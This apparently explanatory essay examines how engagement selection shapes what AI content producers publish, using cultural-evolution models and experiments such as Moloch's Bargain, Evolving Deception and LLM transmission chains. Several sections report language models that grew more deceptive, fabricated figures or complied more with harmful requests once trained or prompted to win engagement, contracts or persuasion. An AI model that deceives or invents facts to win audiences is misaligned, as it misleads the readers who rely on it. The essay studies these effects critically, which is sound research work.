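# What AI content producers converge on when they compete for engagement

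## How selection works on a population of content producers

People and companies use generative AI models to produce posts, articles, advertisements, images and videos, which they publish on online platforms. The platforms record what audiences click, like, share and comment on, and how long they watch. This recorded behaviour, called engagement, matters to publishers because advertisers pay for it, platforms show more of the content that gets it, and other publishers imitate that content.

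An *AI producer* is a generative model together with the prompts, account and operator that decide what it publishes. When many AI producers compete for one audience, those that earn more engagement tend to multiply, because operators reuse prompts that did well, rivals copy popular posts, and companies train new models on output that users picked. This process, called *engagement selection*, can change what the population publishes even if no single producer changes its habits. The question is which *content traits* (measurable properties such as accuracy, emotional tone, moral language, length or novelty) the population converges on, and in particular what happens to accuracy.

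Cultural evolution, a field that took its modern form in the 1970s and 1980s, treats stories, songs, words and techniques as populations of variants whose frequencies change over time. Several papers now apply this approach to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) takes up Brinkmann and colleagues' 2023 argument that recommender systems, chatbots and generative models are changing how culture varies, how it passes from person to person, and which parts of it survive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the training of models on human feedback as cultural selection on the AI itself.

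### What selection needs

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) lists the conditions under which a reproducing population undergoes Darwinian selection. Its members must differ, offspring must inherit some of the differences, and some members must leave more offspring than others.

AI content easily meets the first condition, variation. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can yield a different post each time, and operators also vary the prompts. Inheritance requires a way for later content to come to resemble earlier content, and several exist. The last condition concerns *fitness*, the average number of copies or successors that a variant leaves in the next round.

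Engagement is easy to confuse with fitness, which is how much a piece of content gets copied. A video with ten million views has high engagement but no fitness if nobody imitates it and it never enters a training set. Selection for engagement works only to the extent that people or automated pipelines copy content in proportion to its engagement.

### Posts, accounts and weights

A single post is the simplest thing to copy. *The cultural ecology of social media* (Acerbi, 2026) describes a study by Adamic and colleagues of texts that Facebook users passed on between 2009 and 2011, when the site had no share button and people had to copy and paste. One message about health care was copied word for word more than 470,000 times. On average, though, 11 copies in 100 differed from the original. Some users turned the health care message into a joke about beer or an attack on taxes, while other changes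 looked like mistakes.

Successful strategies can also spread through prompts and accounts. An operator who runs fifty accounts can drop the weakest half and give the survivors' instructions to new ones. Vallinder and Hughes tested a similar process on language-model agents playing a donation game for ten generations. The top half survived each generation, and newcomers wrote their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. But the experiment could not separate the effect of survival from any tendency of the models to rewrite strategies in a particular direction. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies selection to the agents' system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and adds a neutral condition without selection to separate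 the two effects.

Then there are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, start from a familiar case. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, the user enlarges one, and the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset on which others can train. In their model, users choose among $K$ outputs with a probability that rises with a reward $r(x)$, and the next model learns only from the choices. As $K$ grows large, the share of output $x$ in the new model approaches

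$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r}\text{ over current outputs}}$$

This is the simplest form of selection, with $e^{r}$ as fitness. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r}$ rises to the highest value available at the start and that its variance goes to zero, so outputs with any lower reward disappear. The proof assumes that each new model learns the chosen distribution perfectly and that the reward never changes, so it describes a limiting case and not any actual product.

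Companies also train models directly on engagement. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an ad-writing model tuned on click-through rates. A second model first learned to predict which of two ad texts would draw more clicks. It was right on about 57% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so this kind of selection relies on a rough estimate of what audiences click on. Training then pushed the writing model toward texts with high predicted scores, with penalties for length and for departing from the original model.

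The population under selection can be defined in more than one way. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that adjusting weights within one training run is more like the development of a single organism. On that view, the evolving units are whole trained models, which laboratories copy, modify, distil into successors or abandon. Ferbach and colleagues instead treat a model's outputs as the population. Either definition works if it is used consistently throughout an argument.

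Selection within accounts can also favor a trait that selection between accounts disfavors. Suppose that two accounts publish equally often, that 80% of the posts on one and 20% on the other embellish the facts, and that on both accounts an embellished post leaves 0.05 more copies than a plain one. The account that embellishes more loses followers, so its posts leave 0.95 copies on average, compared with 1.05 for the other. The overall share of embellished posts then falls from 50% to 49.3% in one round, even though they leave more copies than plain posts on each account. Someone who looked only at which posts do well within an account would wrongly conclude that embellishment was spreading through the population.

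### Selection and transformation

Content can change in a consistent direction without any selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, trace this point to models by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In what Boyd and Richerson called guided variation, people alter what they have learned, all in a similar direction, and pass on the altered version to others at random. In direct or content bias, a form of biased transmission, people survey the existing variants and adopt some more readily than others, as when parents choose a baby's name from those already in use. Guided variation works with or without existing variety, but content bias changes only how common each variant is, so it stops when variety runs out.

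The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people rarely copy culture and instead rebuild it each time. Hardly anyone retells *Cinderella* word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep reappearing, perhaps because they are easy to remember and to reinvent. Sperber calls such forms *attractors*, meaning that repeated rewriting moves content toward them from different starting points. Claidière and colleagues broaden the idea so that selection becomes a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi use "attraction" only for changes made during retelling. This narrower meaning is more useful for AI content, where choosing what to copy and rewriting it are often separate steps with different causes.

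In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) used simulations to test whether rewriting alone could keep a culture stable. They scattered 100 items over a square. At each step they made new items, each based on a randomly chosen old one and placed some distance from it, usually nearer the centre. No item was more likely than another to be chosen and none was copied faithfully, but the population still gathered at the centre and stayed there.

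It is not settled how much people rewrite what they share on digital media. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, described digital media as a technology that makes transmission more faithful, since a share button reproduces a text exactly. A decade later, Acerbi emphasizes rewriting instead, arguing that perfect copying explains little precisely because it takes no effort, and that most of what circulates has been reworked in some way to suit the person who posts it. Generative models add to this rewriting. An operator who asks a model for "something like this post" gets a rewrite every time, shaped by the model's own tendencies.

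*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that a trend in a population doesn't reveal what selection favoured. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the harder passages. In a third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot even more. Songs became simpler in all three versions, along almost identical curves, even though selection favoured complexity throughout the third. A trend towards more sensational or blander AI content is therefore not, by itself, evidence that audiences rewarded the change.

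### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to separate the two effects exactly. In the form that Nettle uses,

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the value of a trait in one piece of content, such as its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is that piece's fitness. A bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in average accuracy from one round to the next, multiplied by average fitness, which only rescales the change.

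The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if more accurate posts leave more successors, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two have no linear association. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, rewrites it as a product: the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait, times the variance of the trait. So selection stops either when the trait makes no difference to success or when every post has the same value of it. Selection can change the population even when the line fits poorly. Acerbi reports that models predicting engagement from content traits typically explain 10 to 20% of the variation, or less. But over a great many posts luck largely averages out, and even a shallow slope can have a substantial effect if it persists for many rounds.

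The second term covers transformation, where $\Delta z$ is the difference between a post and its successors, such as the accuracy lost when a model rewrites a news report as a short video script. The equation weights this difference by fitness. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains why with the example of sick individuals, whose traits may change a great deal but who do not reproduce and so pass nothing on. Likewise, a model that garbles every text it rewrites does no harm to the next round if nobody copies the results.

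Price's equation is true by definition and does not forecast anything. Nettle stresses that the covariance may be different in the next round. Applying the equation also requires knowing which content descends from which, and this is hard to establish for AI content. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. A copied post has one obvious parent, but a post by a model trained on millions of other posts has, in effect, millions of parents, so its ancestry is unclear. The equation is easiest to apply to posts and prompts. Applying it to model weights requires simplifications like those of Ferbach and colleagues.

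### A worked example

To get a forecast one must add assumptions. Suppose that posts come in two kinds, plain and embellished, and that an embellished post leaves $1+s$ copies for every one that a plain post leaves. Let $s = 0.05$, an engagement advantage of 5%, let producers copy in exact proportion to engagement, and let the embellished kind start at a share $p$ of 10%. After one round of faithful copying its share is

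$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+sp}$$

The denominator is average fitness. The ratio of embellished to plain posts grows by a factor of 1.05 each round, so it takes $\ln 9/\ln 1.05$, or about 45 rounds, to go from 1:9 to 1:1. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the form of Price's equation for a yes-or-no trait. When copies keep their type, the change in share is the covariance between fitness and type. Here the covariance is $s\,p(1-p)$, which, after division by average fitness, adds about 0.45 percentage points in the first round and 1.2 points per round once the population is evenly split. If nothing else affects the shares, embellished posts eventually make up the whole population.

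Now let something else happen. In each round, models rewrite a fraction $m$ of the embellished copies into the plain kind, perhaps because the models tend to tone things down. Then

$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)(1-m)}{1+sp}$$

At equilibrium $p' = p$. Dividing both sides by $p$ leaves $1+sp = (1+s)(1-m)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p^{*} = 1 - \frac{m(1+s)}{s}$$

With $m = 0.02$ the embellished share settles at 58%, where selection adds about 1.2 percentage points each round and rewriting removes the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of situation as a balance between selective improvement and decay in transmission. It is a small case of the quasispecies model, which *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* characterises by constant fitness for each type and mutation in a set direction.

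The share of embellished posts falls quickly as rewriting increases, from 79% at $m = 0.01$ to 58% at 0.02 and 16% at 0.04. It reaches zero at $m = s/(1+s)$, about 4.8%, so rewriting fewer than one copy in twenty is enough to cancel a 5% advantage in engagement. When embellished posts are rare, each leaves 1.05 copies, of which a fraction $1-m$ are still embellished. The variant cannot grow if the product, $1.05(1-m)$, is one or less.

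The share of copies altered on Facebook, 11%, is much higher than that figure. If every alteration had removed the embellishment, an embellished text would have needed an advantage of more than 12% to survive. But many of those users added jokes and slogans, so 11% is an upper bound on $m$, and the true value may have been far lower.

Rewriting can also increase embellishment. Suppose that engagement makes no difference, and that in each round models embellish 3% of plain posts and tone down 1% of embellished ones. The embellished share then approaches $0.03/(0.03+0.01)$, or 75%. Starting from 10%, it passes 50% in the 24th round, about twice as fast as with a 5% engagement advantage and perfect copying. Predicting what AI producers converge on therefore requires knowing how models tend to change posts when they rewrite them, which may differ between models and prompts.

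### Accuracy opposed, carried along or ignored

False content can spread under engagement selection for quite different reasons. Let $a$ stand for the accuracy of a post and $t$ for some other trait, such as how alarming it is. If one fits fitness to both traits at once, the selection term for accuracy splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,a) = b_a\,\mathrm{Var}(a) + b_t\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,a)$$

The coefficient $b_a$ measures how accuracy affects a post's success when alarm stays the same, and $b_t$ measures how alarm affects it when accuracy stays the same.

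If $b_a$ is negative, selection *opposes* accuracy. When two posts are equally alarming, the false one does better, perhaps because it tells people something they would like to be true. If copying is faithful and no other force acts, the false variant spreads until it replaces the true one.

Accuracy is *carried along* if $b_a$ is zero but the other product is not. An experiment by Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, hints at how this could happen. They wrote each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, and asked 202 American volunteers how likely each statement was to be true. The hazard versions scored 4.74 on a seven-point scale and the benefit versions 4.34. Since both versions reported the same fact, a difference in truth cannot explain the gap. This is a *content bias*, a tendency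 to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. The study measured belief, not clicks, but if alarm does earn engagement, a producer who can invent hazards can supply it more easily than one who must wait for real ones. Acerbi makes a similar argument about attention in general, that authors can shape false content to attract it more freely than true content, which is constrained by reality.

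An example with invented numbers shows how far this process can go. Suppose half of all posts are alarming, 40% of alarming posts and 10% of calm ones are false, and alarming posts leave 5% more copies than calm ones. At the start, a quarter of all posts are false. That share grows by about 0.4 percentage points in the first round, although no reader prefers falsehood. It stops growing at 40%, when the calm posts are gone, because true and false alarming posts leave equally many copies. If posts left more copies because they were false, the share would keep growing past 40%.

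If engagement is unrelated to accuracy, selection has no systematic effect on accuracy. Average accuracy then depends on chance and on transformation, meaning the errors that models introduce or correct as they write.

Each case needs a different remedy. If selection works against accuracy, somebody has to change what gets rewarded, for example by altering the *ranking metric*, the score a platform uses to decide what to show. If falsehood spreads because false content tends to be more alarming, a platform can reduce it by rewarding alarm less, though this also buries some true warnings. Producers can also weaken the link by making accurate content as gripping as invented content. These measures help little if accuracy doesn't affect engagement. In that case, the remedy is better fact-checking by the model or the editor before publication, and even modest improvements should last because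 selection doesn't work against them.

### When "equilibrium" is the wrong word

The 58% in the worked example is an equilibrium, a state that persists. (In creator games, which model publishers as strategic players, "equilibrium" means that no producer gains by changing strategy alone.) The population settles there only if $s$ and $m$ stay constant for a long time, because near 58% a disturbance takes about 24 rounds to shrink by half. If a platform revises its ranking every ten rounds, or operators switch to a new model with different habits, the equilibrium will keep moving and the population will hardly ever reach it. Acerbi mentions one such revision, a 2025 LinkedIn update that began to bring back posts several weeks old. A share measured in such conditions describes only the moment of measurement, so a report can claim at most a trend.

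Users' tastes also change, partly in response to the content itself. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) extended the retraining loop of Ferbach and colleagues by letting users' preferences drift toward whatever the model currently produces. If the model trains only on what users pick, every possible output can become an equilibrium, in which the model produces nothing else and users want nothing else. An output locks in if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' tastes, so predicting which equilibrium the system will reach requires knowing its history. But Wei and colleagues proved that if a large enough share of each round's training data comes from a fixed outside source, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.

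There are four main forecasts of how selection for engagement will change AI content. The first is that competition increases falsehood and outrage, because audiences respond to them and the producers that supply them multiply. The second is that AI producers converge on bland, agreeable and uniform content, because models keep rewriting whatever they receive toward the same few patterns. The third is that quality and gaming tricks increase together, because both raise measured engagement. Gaming tricks are features that do this while making the content worse for the person consuming it. The fourth is that audiences keep content reasonably accurate by turning away from sources that mislead them.

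## The view that competition for engagement breeds falsehood and outrage

The first view is that AI producers competing for engagement drift toward falsehood and outrage even if nobody intends to deceive. Invented or exaggerated details sometimes attract attention and take almost no effort to write, and few readers can check them.

### Why invention is cheap

A producer willing to invent details can also use true ones, so its most engaging post is at least as engaging as an honest producer's. The difference may be tiny when the true story is gripping. But inventing still saves work, since a reporter has to phone a hospital to learn how many people died, while a language model can write a wrong number as easily as the right one.

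Invention becomes costly only if somebody notices. Suppose that an invented detail raises a producer's engagement by a fraction $g$, that the audience discovers the invention with probability $q$, and that discovery costs the producer a fraction $L$ of its engagement. On average, the detail pays if

$$g > qL$$

If inventing something gains a producer 2% and being caught loses 50%, invention is worthwhile unless the audience catches more than one invention in 25. Few people who see a casualty figure from a distant city can check it before deciding whether to "like" it, and many never try. If $q$, the chance of being caught, is close to zero, even a small gain makes invention worthwhile. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that low-credibility content on X gets a larger share of its engagement from instant reactions than high-credibility content does, though high-credibility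 content gets more engagement in total.

Even a small gain matters if selection repeats it over many rounds. Operators who refuse to embellish also lose readers to those who do. Once everyone embellishes, nobody has an advantage and readers are worse informed. Economists have modelled parts of this process. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) cites models in which competition for attention lowers the quality of information, and in which misinformation benefits its producers when the short-term gain outweighs the loss of credibility.

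### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment on this question is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Mark Liberman (2025), in the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?*, traces the title to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander took the god Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used him as a symbol for traps in which competitors race to the bottom.

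El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be honest as well as successful. For social media, the model had to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

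For each source text, the model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members from short character descriptions, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character commented on both messages and chose one, and the majority decided the winner. The audience did not see the source text.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these contests. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the winning messages, along with the reasoning it wrote before them, and discards the losers. If $a$ is the source text, $m_y$ the winning output and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, training minimises

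$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

This makes the winning outputs more probable. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\right]$$

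Here $t_i$ is audience member $i$'s comment, $k$ is 20, and $\lambda$, the weight of the comments, is 1. The extra term gives the model information about why a message won. Neither formula contains a term for accuracy, so honesty depends on the model's earlier training and on the instruction to stay faithful.

Training made the models more popular. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained Qwen 57.5% of the time, which El and Zou report as a gain of 7.5 points over an even split. This gain is relative to a single rival, and if both rivals trained equally well, each would again win half the time. The other gains with this audience ranged from almost nothing for Qwen's sales pitches to 6.3 points for Llama's sales pitches.

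El and Zou checked the test messages for harm by asking GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, one question about each kind of problem. GPT-4o flagged the following shares of messages.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Figures absent from the source, in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
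| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Figures absent from the source, in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

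Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more faithful to the figures in the articles.

### How large the effect is

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, the most striking being 188.6% more disinformation on social media. For Qwen, that was a rise from 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 pitches to about 27, which could easily be chance. Except for social media, the abstract also combines figures from different models and training methods. For example, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, from Llama trained with text feedback, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning.

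"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what GPT-4o counted, which was whether a message contained numbers or statistics that the source did not. El and Zou give the example of an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model gave no numbers. After rejection fine-tuning it gave the correct ones, and after text feedback it wrote that the bomb had killed 80. That error of under 3% looks more like careless rounding than propaganda, yet it counts the same as an entirely invented death toll. A post with a made-up quotation but no new numbers would pass. The measure shows how faithful a model is to the figures in its source, which is only part of accuracy.

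Training may have raised the error rate by making posts more specific, since a post without figures can't get one wrong. The later Quetta posts were more specific than the earlier ones. Imitating the winners of one round may also not explain the whole increase. There are two posts for every winner, so the share of winners with an invented figure can be at most twice the share among all posts. A model that imitated the winners exactly would have gone from 1.66% to at most 3.3%, but Qwen reached 4.79% after text feedback. The starting rate is uncertain, so the calculation proves little by itself, but it suggests that Qwen learned something broader than which inventions had won. It may have learned to use more figures and then got some of them wrong.

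El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, in which GPT-4o-mini played people with random combinations of age, sex, education, income and place of residence. They present the results as support for the first set, but the disinformation results are mixed. Qwen's disinformation rate in social media posts rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback and fell to 2.38% with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's fell with both methods. Across both audiences, training made social media posts more popular in all eight cases and increased invented figures in three.

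The untrained models also had different rates in the two experiments, 1.66% and 2.70% for Qwen and 7.78% and 5.86% for Llama, although no audience had yet influenced them. Rates can therefore differ by one or two percentage points between batches of posts. Qwen's rate rose by more than that after text feedback, though only slightly more with the second audience. El and Zou report small margins of error, but these come from running GPT-4o three times as a judge. They did not repeat the training, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

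Populist language increased in all eight cases, by 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points. In one example, a candidate was a "defender of our Constitution" before training and opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterwards. The experiment used GPT-4o to detect charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which are only a rough sign of outrage. Even so, the results support the prediction of more heated language better than the prediction of more falsehood.

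### Objections to the experiment

GPT-4o could have misjudged the messages, so El and Zou labelled 20 examples for each of the five questions by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o in 18 of 20 cases on invented figures in social media posts, but in only 16 on unsafe encouragement. Samples this small can't rule out error rates of a few percent, which is about the size of the effects. Comparing a model before and after training would largely cancel a constant error, but not one that grew as posts became more specific or more emphatic.

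The simulated audience is a bigger problem. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the use of a few simulated personas a significant limitation. GPT-4o-mini could not look up the Quetta death toll, remember that an account had misled it the week before, or read a correction in the replies, so the experiment sets $q$ to nearly zero. It shows what can happen when fabrication goes unpunished, but not how often that is the case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the harm, and they propose a future test with human feedback.

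The experiment also did not reach an equilibrium. Each model trained once, on contests between its own messages, and never faced a rival that had also adapted. Further rounds might not bring ever more falsehood, since the two models' rates of invented figures in social media posts moved toward roughly 5% from opposite sides. Before training, the rates ranged from 1.66% to 7.78%. After text feedback, they were 4.79% for Qwen with both audiences, and 5.53% and 5.66% for Llama. With two models and one round, this may be a coincidence, but if training steadily increased falsehood, both models' rates would have risen.

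### What happens with human audiences

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested selection for persuasion, rather than engagement, with real people. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far the participants' opinions moved. They also used another model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

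In one condition, a second model predicted which of at least 12 replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that one. Among open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Choosing replies for their effect on people can therefore reduce accuracy, but the loss here was small, and participants had no reason to expect to talk to the chatbot again.

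But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no positive link with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Models were persuasive when they made many claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

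In this case, selection for dense information also brings in falsehood, as in the Quetta example, where the error came in with the figures. A producer under this pressure would do just as well with true claims if it had enough of them, but models can keep producing sentences after they run out of reliable facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage. This is close to what El and Zou call rejection fine-tuning, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion. Accuracy may have improved because many of the conversations came from stronger models with more knowledge than Llama. Imitating successful content can evidently make a producer more accurate if that content is more accurate than its own.

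### Models that learn from popular posts

Other researchers have trained models on content that real users liked. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, collected 2.7 million comments on Brazilian videos about climate change. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 10% of emotional comments with the most likes, and trained another copy on a random selection. They estimated how popular a generated comment would be by counting the likes on the most similar real comment. The model trained on popular comments scored 7.25, and the other scored 2.20.

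No live audience saw the generated comments, and the method is partly circular, because a model trained to sound like popular comments will tend to resemble other popular comments. The study does show that a small model can learn a popular style from examples alone. The results for false content give less support to the view that competition breeds falsehood. A model trained on comments denying climate change scored 1.91, while one trained on comments accepting it scored 3.23. A version trained on extreme denial scored 2.37, and its comments tended to be more detailed and more intense. Since Dong and colleagues compared each model with comments of its own kind, these scores mostly reflect what Brazilian viewers already liked, and they liked comments denying climate change less than comments accepting it.

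In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four models further training on either short posts from X with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, or long posts with none. When Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning on a test of science questions, it scored 57.2% after training on the short, popular posts and 72.1% after the long, ignored ones. After the popular posts, it also skipped reasoning steps more often and complied more readily with harmful requests, and its psychopathy score on a personality questionnaire rose from 39.7 to 75.7 out of 100.

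The two sets of posts differed in both length and popularity, but Xing and colleagues found that popularity predicted the damage better. They did not measure whether the models later wrote false posts. If the damage carries over to writing, engagement could lower accuracy even when no audience prefers falsehood, because models that learn from popular posts reason less carefully. In the Price equation, this would be transformation, not selection.

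People are already building systems of this kind. Meta ran A/B tests of the ad-writing model described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe Walter, a prototype that writes social media posts about news articles and learns from engagement on Bluesky. Walter earns a reward when its post resembles a past post that did well for its author. The listed penalties cover echoing, repetition and lack of variety, but not inaccuracy. Krishnan and Evans note that high engagement may reflect quality, controversy or manipulation, and a reward of this kind does not distinguish between them.

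### Larger models and more rounds

Several experiments from 2026 address the objections that El and Zou used small models and a single round. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six larger models, including GPT-5, bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. GPT-4o played a client who saw only the bidders' public statements, while a second copy of GPT-4o compared those statements with each bidder's true abilities. After a session, the bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

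The share of turns with deceptive content rose in all six models, even though the instructions didn't mention deception. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%, while the success rate rose from 6% to 48%. Agents that Ying and colleagues steered toward honesty also won often. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every time, but the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session from it, which weakens the evidence that honesty succeeds. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that in bargaining, too, more successful models deceive more, and that reinforcement learning increases both success and deception.

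The drift toward deception is therefore not limited to small models. Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish that, because each agent revised its strategy only once and never faced the consequences. A client who hired a dishonest bidder couldn't discover the lie and refuse the next offer.

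*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 rounds of competition for a high rank with an AI system that recommends sources, rather than for engagement. In each round, a model ranked documents such as product descriptions, news and debate texts. The top 10% stayed unchanged, and another model rewrote about 29% of the rest to share the winners' most distinctive features, with instructions to preserve factual claims. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found fabrication in 3.4%. The share that passed every check was 90.3% in the earliest round audited and 96.4% in round 15, so the rewrites did not become less honest as the competition went on.

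This counts against the idea that repeated competition corrupts content whatever the circumstances. However, the rewriter never learned from its successes and was told every time to preserve the facts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, by contrast, winning messages changed the model that wrote the next ones. Even a constant error rate can add up. Over 20 rounds, a document that never reached the top would go through five or six rewrites. If each had a 3.4% chance of adding a fabrication and none ever removed one, about 18% of such documents would contain at least one by the end. Gao and colleagues found that average quality, which included factual accuracy, stayed about the same in several of the six subject areas and rose in retail. Either the fabrications were too minor to affect the scores, or later rewrites removed some of them.

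## The view that AI producers converge on bland and uniform content

Gao and colleagues told their rewriting model to preserve the facts, and it usually did. With looser instructions, models change texts much more, often in the same directions whatever the subject. The second view holds that these tendencies shape what AI producers publish more than the audience's tastes do. On this view, content becomes more moderate, polite and conventional, and different operators' output becomes similar because many of them use the same few models.

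### A news story after a hundred rewrites

Researchers usually study this drift with a *transmission chain*, an experiment in which each participant or model rewrites the previous one's text, as in the game of telephone. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to run 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. At each step, a fresh copy of the model read a text and passed on its "important parts" to the next AI agent. After the last step, the model wrote a version for a human reader.

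One text was an invented 195-word news report about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. It contained 26 details to check for, including names, dates, percentages and quotations. On average, 8.8 of them survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, and after that the number stayed close to nine. The text shrank to about 50 words but stayed on topic, because the model mostly deleted details without replacing them.

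Some kinds of detail lasted much longer than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, the city council in half of them, and the result of the council's vote in 30%. Percentages, quotations and durations had half-lives of one to three steps. Hedges and the claims of people in the story disappeared fastest, with a half-life of one step. In the original report, a councilman who had voted against the plan argued that its budget was likely to increase. A rewrite that keeps the increase but drops "likely" and the councilman presents his prediction as fact. Ghafouri and Ferrara call this certainty inflation. But since claims vanished as quickly as hedges, many such warnings probably disappeared.

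Certainty sometimes converged on a moderate level instead of rising. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different degrees of confidence. One called the link speculative and another called it a "mathematical fact". Their assertiveness ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps all ten were near 4.4, because the model had made the tentative versions more assertive and the assertive ones more tentative. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing from the final text's tone about how sure the original writer was. A moderate tone suits some claims, but it makes a well-established finding sound as doubtful as a guess.

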